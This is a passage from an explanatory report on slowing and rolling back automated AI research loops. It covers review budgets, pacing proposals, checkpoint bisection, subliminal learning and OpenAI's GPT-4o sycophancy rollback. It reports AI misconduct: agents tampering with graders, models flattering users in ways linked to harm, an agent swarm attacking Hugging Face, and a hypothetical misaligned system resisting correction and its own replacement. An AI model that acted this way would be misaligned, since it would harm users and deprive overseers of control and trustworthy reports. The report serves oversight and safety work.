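Some loops, such as self-play, update a model's weights continuously and produce no separate changes to count. A team can instead limit how far the model may move from the last checkpoint that a person reviewed. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

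$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the probability that the reviewed model gives answer *x* to a prompt, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the current model does. If the two models behave identically, *D* is zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of answer has changed by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If the loop must stop when *D* reaches 0.02, no kind of answer can become more than 10 percentage points more likely.

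The limit also restricts useful learning. A model that goes from solving a problem 30% of the time to 60% has to move 30 points, so it would need at least three reviews on the way. The limit can also miss a drastic change in the answers to a few rare prompts, because the team has to average *D* over many prompts and such a change barely affects the average. Small permitted moves also add up, so the team should compare the model with a much older checkpoint as well.

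Scheduled stops are easier to run. The loop halts at a fixed time, such as Friday evening, and restarts when the reviewers have caught up. Stopping for the weekend cuts a seven-day loop's running time by 29%. Running the loop all week at 71% of its speed would produce the same output, but reviewers would return on Monday morning to about 57 unread changes, and the loop would already have built on some of them.

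If each model helps to build the next, a team can also delay using a new model to build its successor. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a hash of the new model's weights with an outside auditor, then use that model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The hash lets the auditor confirm that the model in use is the one that went through the waiting period. The period would start at ten days and could rise to ninety, since some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or long tasks, take longer to show up.

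In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. The company could also keep training the waiting model. annawang considered blocking this, but thought companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research continues with the older models during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given.

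### The daily review budget

In the running example, the four reviewers can examine 20 changes a day. If the team keeps 20% of that free so that queues stay short, it can plan for 16 reviews. Ten go to the high-risk changes that a person has to approve. The stricter alarm setting produces about three alarms a day, which leaves three reviews for random audits.

| Reviews a day | Now | High-risk changes double | Doubled, with a slower loop |
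|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk changes | 10 | 20 | 11.2 |
| Alarms | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Random audits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 16.2 | 26.2 | 16.0 |
| Share of the team's 20 reviews | 81% | 131% | 80% |

The budget fits, but the random audits are slow. At three a day, the team needs 164 ÷ 3 ≈ 55 working days, or 11 weeks, to complete the random sample of 164. In that time the loop accepts about 2,200 changes, of which about 44 would be faulty at a fault rate of 2%.

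The team can speed this up without hiring anyone, because random audits, unlike most other reviews, can wait. On quiet days, reviewers could audit the next changes in the random sample, setting them aside when something urgent arrives. If this added two audits a day on average, the sample would take 33 working days. The team should still draw the sample in advance, so that reviewers with a free half-hour don't choose the shortest changes.

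Now suppose the number of high-risk changes doubles to 20 a day, perhaps because the agents start proposing new data filters, while the total stays at 40. The team needs to do 26.2 reviews a day but has capacity for 20. It can slow the loop or add reviewers.

Let *v* be the loop's new speed as a fraction of its old one. High-risk changes and alarms fall in proportion to *v*. The three audits stay, because the size of the random sample doesn't depend on how many changes the loop accepts. To fit everything into 16 reviews,

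$$20v + 3.2v + 3 = 16, \qquad v = \frac{13}{23.2} \approx 0.56$$

so the loop has to run at about 56% of its old speed. That means 224 experiments a day instead of 400, and about 22 accepted changes instead of 40.

To keep the loop at full speed, the team needs enough reviewers for 26.2 reviews to use only 80% of their capacity:

$$\frac{26.2}{0.8} = 32.75 \text{ reviews a day}, \qquad \frac{32.75}{5} = 6.55$$

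The review team has to grow from four people to seven. Six could do 30 reviews a day, but if one review in ten sent a change back for another round, they would face about 29 and have almost no slack. Without those repeat reviews, six people would have as much spare capacity as the present team.

New reviewers also take time to learn the work, and the existing ones have to teach them. A sensible team would therefore slow the loop before hiring, and speed it up again once the new reviewers can find planted faults.

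The team would lose fewer changes if, instead of slowing everything equally, it let the 20 routine changes through at full speed and limited only the high-risk ones. After alarms and audits, it has 9.8 reviews a day left for those. The loop would then accept about 30 changes a day instead of 22, with only one or two fewer high-risk changes among them. But the agents would keep proposing high-risk changes faster than the team could review them, so the team would have to either tell the agents to stop or discard about half of the proposals. Slowing the whole loop might be better if the high-risk changes bring most of the improvement.

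### Speed limits for a whole company

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to companies in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic. The slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, propose "AI development speed limits". A company's safety policy would state how fast the company could safely improve its models with its current protections. The review budget applies this idea on a smaller scale, with four reviewers allowing about ten high-risk changes a day and seven allowing about twenty.

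Davidson didn't give a number for companies, but did name two signs that should make a company pause if its protections weren't ready:

- Progress in software, meaning every source of improvement except computing power, has doubled. The company makes as much in under 18 months as it would have made in three years at the pace of 2020–23.
- AI can carry out so many research tasks by itself that the company can't confidently rule out a significant acceleration soon.

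A company would also need approval from a responsible outside party before improving its models rapidly. Davidson recognised that waiting for human approval could hold back progress even if AI did the thinking a hundred times faster, and said this could be "a very sensible bottleneck".

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It recommends protections rather than speed limits, and companies should have them in place before their AI crosses either of two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power.

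At the second threshold, AI agents could improve themselves to a catastrophic level within about a year, with little computing power and only a few people helping. By then, a company should be promptly telling its government about new catastrophic risks, and should have security strong enough to stop anyone, including its own AI, from stealing its critical software.

Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and nothing happens to a company that crosses one unprepared. They also warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

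According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for US law.

| Option | Example | A difficulty that the group admits |
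|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | People would still find ways to run models more cheaply |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows the early, less dangerous stages most |
| Compulsory lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
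| Ceiling on risk | Each company may run at most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | The estimates are subjective, and companies will put pressure on the assessors |

The minimum shares cap research by leaving only 5% of a company's computing power for improving its models. The AI Futures Project expects that some safety research would also improve the models, and counts this as another 5%. An auditor would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so the proposal requires companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety research would then be paying for work that also benefited its rivals.

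The faster models improve, the more capability the lag rule gives up. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate dramatically could therefore accept the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

The group regards the ceiling on risk as the best option if governments could carry it out well, but its example figure is startling. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach

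$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 17} \approx 40\%$$

after 17 months. The group calls this enormously high and contrasts it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It chose the figure because it assumes, for the sake of the example, that developing such systems at full speed would carry a 75% risk, and that 40% is about the best the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China.

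### What the companies have promised

The heads of the leading companies now say they want to slow down. In September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments.

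That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own. The company admits it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, but it still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, but that response to one incident doesn't commit the company to pausing again.

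Anthropic had a stronger commitment than any of these until February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause even if nobody else did. It has since adopted some smaller measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei recommends laws that would, among other things, require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the wording, in which the company calls the wait an experiment. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to research aimed at making future models more capable.

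A fourteen-day wait includes ten working days, in which the running example's four reviewers could do 200 reviews if they dropped everything else. That is enough for a random sample of 164. At the budget's three audits a day, they would finish only 30. A company that waits to allow time for review therefore also has to move people onto the work.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait would delay it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because each new generation has to wait again, but they are still short because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The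 result depends on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, though the reason for the small effect seems sound.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It also moved staff to security work during the delay, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

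This delay probably matters more than the 14-day wait, since it holds back the next model itself. But it covers only one model, and Anthropic can decide differently about the one after. The company can also shorten the 14-day wait whenever it likes, whereas under annawang's proposal a legislature would set the period and an auditor would hold the evidence.

Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström first compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, would pause AI research as soon as possible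 and try hard to reach an agreement with China. It would resume slowly only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. So the disagreement is partly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of careful work would solve it, moderate pacing makes sense. Lifland doubts that would be enough, even with AI doing much of the work.

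### The case against slowing down

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With margins that small, even a six-week pause is a real sacrifice, and a company that made many such sacrifices might no longer be able to influence anyone.

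A law that applied to every US company would mostly remove the domestic part of this problem, but competition from China would be harder to address. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. On that estimate, a 60-day wait, with its four-month effect, would leave the US ahead, while a pause lasting several years would need China's agreement.

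The group also argues that slowing down could help the United States keep its lead. If China can steal a new model soon after a US company trains it, the country gains little from building it faster, and the company would do better to improve its security first. This is plausible only if the company uses the time for security.

Slowing down can also hold back safety research, which needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense for this reason, and compares studying those early models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Because today's models can deceive and attack, he thinks researchers would now have plenty to do with extra time. The AI Futures Project would also prefer to spend most of that time at a late stage, when models can help more with the research.

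A throttle can exempt safety work, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. But much research makes models both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure will be tempted to label it as safety work to avoid the delay. Requiring companies to publish exempted research would reduce that temptation, though it might also keep them from using their real production code in safety experiments, since publication would reveal that code. The running example avoids the problem because its throttle counts changes of every kind, but this means it delays a better monitor as much as a better coding agent, which is sometimes unwise.

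For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on whether to set "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The difficulty of defining thresholds came up often in the interviews.

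The researchers raised several problems:

- A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, tends to drift away from the danger it stands for, while a vague one such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure.
- Checking that companies comply could be "a nightmare", as one put it, and might require an unacceptable amount of surveillance.
- A limit that comes too early blocks useful work, and one that comes too late is useless.

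One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is fair, because a fixed rule can't distinguish a harmless breakthrough from a dangerous one, but it stops the loop regardless of anyone's arguments.

Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR later measured, so some may have changed their minds. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some joined on the recommendation of others, so their views may not reflect those of the field.

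These objections apply less to a throttle based on review capacity, because the team only has to know how much its people can review, not predict when AI will become dangerous. Transparency doesn't replace such a throttle. If a company reports that its reviewers examine half of its high-risk changes, the public is better informed, but the other half still go unreviewed.

However, a throttle also has to define which models it covers. Anthropic's wait covers a model that "advances the frontier", and a company could try to avoid such a rule by making many small updates that each seem too minor to count. annawang's version makes this harder by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains add up until the rule applies, though somebody still has to decide how large a gain is enough.

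Who should decide is also in doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports a similar suspicion that such warnings are partly a business strategy. A company's stake in a rule is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce it, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

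In his second essay, Amodei partly answers this by calling for federal legislation that would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

It is unclear whether the US government could act without a new law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no existing statute explicitly mentions shares of computing power, training runs or limits on capability. The government would probably have to stretch emergency or wartime powers that nobody has used to pace a technology, and the Supreme Court has recently read one of those laws narrowly.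 If that is right, the compulsory versions of these proposals depend on Congress.

A legal limit also depends on how much the regulator can review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate models before their release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model. If CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and companies submitted three models a month, one model in three could reach the public before its evaluation was complete.

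## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding what the loop built after it. However slowly a loop runs, once someone finds a fault, the team has to remove it and everything that came from it. How much work that takes depends on the detection delay, the time between when a fault enters the loop and when someone finds it. In the running example, random audits that take 8.2 working days to find a fault leave about 330 accepted changes to examine, and slower audits that take 55 days leave about 2,200.

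### The procedure

1. Stop the loop, along with any other job that uses its outputs.
2. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone tries a fix, copy the current checkpoint, data, code and logs to storage that the loop can't write to, and switch off the automatic deletion of old checkpoints.
3. Find the first affected checkpoint.
4. Trace everything that came from it, including generated data, code, scores and other models.
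5. Restore the last checkpoint from before the fault, with the code, data and grader that belonged to it.
6. Repair the cause. If a faulty data filter is still in place, the restored model will learn the same fault again.
7. Test before restarting. The restored model should pass the test that exposed the fault, and the preserved faulty model should still fail it. If both pass, the test has stopped working. The team should then train for a short time and test again, because some faults reappear only when training resumes.

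People under pressure tend to go straight from the first step to the fifth. The model then seems to work again, but nobody knows whether the restored checkpoint was saved before the fault, or what else the fault has affected.

### What to save besides the weights

The weights are enough to run a model, but not to resume its training where it left off or to find out what went wrong.

| Also save | What the team can't do without it |
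|---|---|
| Optimiser state, the training algorithm's running averages of recent updates | Continue training smoothly |
| Training data, its order and the position reached | Tell which examples the model had seen |
| Random seeds | Repeat a run to see whether chance caused the fault |
| Grader and harness versions | Compare old scores with new ones |
| Logs of changes, approvals and failed attempts | Trace what came from what |

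The optimiser state takes up most of a checkpoint's storage. In a common set-up, each weight takes two bytes, while the optimiser's two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight take another twelve. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 14 gigabytes to run and 98 to resume training. A team short of storage could keep only the weights from its older checkpoints, which are enough for testing. It could still restart training from those weights, but the optimiser would have to build up its averages again and the run would differ from the original.

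To check that nothing is missing, a team can restore yesterday's checkpoint on a spare machine, train for a hundred steps and compare the results with yesterday's log. The results should match closely but may not be identical, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

### Finding the first bad checkpoint

If the oldest checkpoint is good and the newest is bad, the team can test the one halfway between them. If it is bad, the fault appeared there or earlier, and if it is good, the fault appeared later. Either way, one test rules out half of the candidates. Repeating this is called bisection, and for *N* candidates it takes about

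$$\log_2 N$$

tests, rounded up. With one checkpoint a day for 55 days, six tests find the first bad one. Finding the responsible change among all 2,200 would take twelve, but the team would have to rebuild the model as it stood between checkpoints. In a loop like autoresearch, where each version trains in five minutes, that is an hour's work. For a large model it may cost too much, and the team would have to read the 40 changes from the day in question instead.

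Bisection needs a reliable test because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 90% of the time, all six tests in the search are right only 53% of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises this to 95%, but takes 30 tests in total. This works only if the errors are independent, so each repeat needs fresh questions.

A fault that appears gradually is harder to locate. Suppose a model flatters its users in 2% of its answers, and a faulty reward adds 0.2 percentage points a day. If the test counts a checkpoint as bad when the rate is above 6%, bisection will identify day 21 as the first bad checkpoint. The team will then restore day 20, when the model already flattered users three times as often as normal. Measuring the rate at every saved checkpoint takes more tests, but it shows more accurately when the rise began.

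OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a gradual fault of this kind, in which its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the level didn't seem alarming. After GPT-5.4, staff noticed a bigger increase and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

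They then looked at the training rewards instead of searching for a first bad checkpoint. They compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. When a fault has no clear starting point, looking for its cause this way can work better than looking for the checkpoint where it began.

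Bisection also assumes that the fault stays once it has appeared, and that one change caused it. If two changes cause the fault only in combination, the search will find whichever came later. Someone may then remove only that change, and a future change could combine with the earlier one to cause the fault again.

### Tracing what the faulty model produced

A faulty model may have written training data that later models will learn from, and code that still runs in the harness. Restoring old weights does not remove either. Wang and colleagues found tampering that had survived in this way among the ancestors of a system's best agent.

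The habit of mentioning goblins spread partly through data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later training, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When staff searched its training examples, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool it just added an instruction to the prompt. That seems proportionate for a harmless habit but would be a poor remedy for a dangerous one, because the tendency remains in the weights and returns if anyone removes the instruction.

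To trace a fault's effects, a team needs lineage, the record of which data, code and checkpoints went into each later model. Suppose a bad checkpoint from day 12 generates 10,000 problems on day 13. The loop trains on them from day 14, and on day 16 someone uses them to train a new reward model, which scores everything from then on. Restoring the checkpoint from day 11 would leave the problems in the training set and the new reward model in use. With a complete lineage, a program can list everything that used the bad checkpoint, then everything that used anything on that list, and continue until it finds nothing new.

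An event log is a good way to keep this record. Nakajima's *Regimes* loop keeps a log that the system can add to but not rewrite. Applying the entries in order produces the current state, so anyone can rebuild an earlier state by stopping partway through. The system also stores each model or tool response. As long as those responses remain available, it can replay a run exactly without calling the model again.

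Replaying the log can reproduce what the loop did, but not what it would have done without the fault, because a different prompt or checkpoint would need new responses that nobody has stored. The log also misses anything that bypasses it, such as a researcher copying a dataset into another project by hand. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute and may not produce identical weights, so saved checkpoints are still needed alongside the log.

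### Subliminal learning

A word filter can catch goblins because they are visible in the text. Some traits pass between models through data that seems to have nothing to do with them, an effect called subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

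1. They told a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers, producing 30,000 continuations.
3. A filter removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers, then asked for its favourite animal.
5. For comparison, they trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

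Students often acquired the teacher's preference. The effect could be very large when the researchers used politicians instead of animals. In one case with a Qwen model, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. Cloud's team had also tested misalignment as a trait and used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

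Inspecting the numbers didn't help much. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the effect was uneven. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found the same in three models. They trace the effect mostly to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction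 to love owls shifts the teacher's activity in that direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity the same way. Since different models represent ideas differently, this would explain why the teacher and student usually have to share a base model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict both limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Using small models, they found transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was much weaker there. In the table, a student counts as affected if its preference was stronger than every control student's.

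| Teacher and student | Students affected | Typical rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A training loop usually falls in or near the top row, because each model starts from the previous one or from the same base. After a rollback, the team should therefore discard all the data the faulty model generated, rather than filter it for signs of the fault. This may be overcautious, because the researchers deliberately gave their teacher models strong preferences, and a real training set would mix the faulty data with much other data. But generating 10,000 new problems takes much less work than a second rollback.

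The lineage should also record which models were used as teachers. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote all the training text itself, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The preference still passed to the student, and a few hundred distinct texts had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. In a case like this, a team that looked only for training data written by the faulty model would find none.

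The restored model needs to be tested for inherited traits with the prompts used in training as well as those it will receive in use. When Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves, it mentioned them in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Their students also tended to answer "wolverine" instead of "wolf", and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise found that students can pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the exact original fault may be too narrow.

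### How long to keep checkpoints

A rollback is possible only if a clean checkpoint still exists. Let *D* be the detection delay and *g* the gap between saved checkpoints. In the worst case, a fault enters just before a save, so the last clean checkpoint is already almost *g* old. By the time anyone discovers the fault, that checkpoint is almost *D* + *g* old. If the team deletes checkpoints after a time *R*, it can be sure of having a clean one only if

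$$R \ge D_{\max} + g$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the longest plausible detection delay. With daily checkpoints, a delay of 8.2 working days requires 9.2 days of checkpoints, and a delay of 55 requires 56. A team that keeps only five days' worth has no clean checkpoint left in either case.

Even 56 days is too short for the longest plausible delay, because the sample of 164 reviews has only a 90% chance of finding a fault. Raising that chance to 99% takes 327 reviews, or 109 working days at three a day, so the team should keep daily checkpoints for 110 working days, or 22 weeks. Deletion software usually counts weekends, so the setting has to be 154 days. If the team doesn't suspend deletion as soon as it finds the fault, it also has to allow for the time the investigation takes.

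It doesn't need to keep all 110 checkpoints. Ten daily checkpoints followed by 21 weekly ones cover 115 working days with 31 saved copies. Because the older checkpoints are five working days apart, the formula requires 114 working days of coverage. Rollback is also less precise, and may discard up to four extra days of work, or 160 accepted changes. It has to keep each checkpoint's data, code and logs for as long as the checkpoint itself.

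No retention period is long enough to guarantee that the team will still have a checkpoint from before a fault its audits can't detect, such as the slow loss of rare topics. Permanently keeping a few checkpoints, perhaps one from the start of each major stage of training, takes little storage and gives the team an earlier version to return to if such a fault is eventually discovered.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

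In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. People had chosen the changes in this update, so it wasn't a closed loop, but automatic reward signals had trained the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Thursday 24 April: the company began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
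- Sunday 27 April: it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing one change at a time could not have revealed this combined effect.

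Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy, and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

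Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

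The rollback was fast, but it may have restored the wrong version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, the company went back to an update from late March that was itself too flattering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. The company had also received strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. An earlier version would have been safer in this respect, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. It released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

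### When the faulty model is the better one

OpenAI's choice in April will tempt any team whose faulty model is also its most capable. The benefit of keeping the model shows up in benchmarks, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on someone else. A long detection delay makes the temptation stronger because rolling back discards more sound work. In the running example, a 55-day rollback discards about 44 faulty changes and more than 2,150 sound ones.

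Much of that work is recoverable. The loop can reapply the old changes to the restored checkpoint and keep those that still pass under the repaired grader. The team should leave out any change that the lineage connects to the fault. At 400 experiments a day and one experiment per change, retesting all 2,200 changes would take five and a half days, or longer if the changes depend on one another. Reading them all would take the four reviewers 110 working days, so they might read only the 550 or so high-risk ones, which would still take more than 27 days. A team that compares the faulty model with a restored checkpoint should therefore consider the effort needed to redo the work, which is often much less than the apparent loss in capability suggests.

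Sometimes a partial repair is the better choice, as it probably was with the goblins. A team can choose more honestly if it settles in advance which faults always require a full rollback, however good the model is. Deception, sabotage and tampering with the grader would be sensible candidates, because each casts doubt on the scores that make the model look worth keeping.

### What a rollback can't undo

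Restoring a checkpoint doesn't affect anything that has already left the training system. It can't recall leaked data or repair servers that an agent has broken into. If people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't make them go back to an older version.

A rollback also can't undo harm to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from the reporting how many of these crises a less flattering version would have prevented, but the rollback came too late for those who were harmed. A team that releases models needs a way to find and warn people affected by a fault, as well as a way to replace the model.

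Lermen argues that rollback could stop being an option. Today a developer can expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain it or pause, but a future misaligned system far more capable than people might resist correction and prevent its own replacement. Nobody has observed such a case, but some precautions are worth taking anyway because they also protect against ordinary accidents. The saved checkpoints and the controls that stop the loop should be on systems that its agents can't reach, and the team should practise a full restoration before it needs one.
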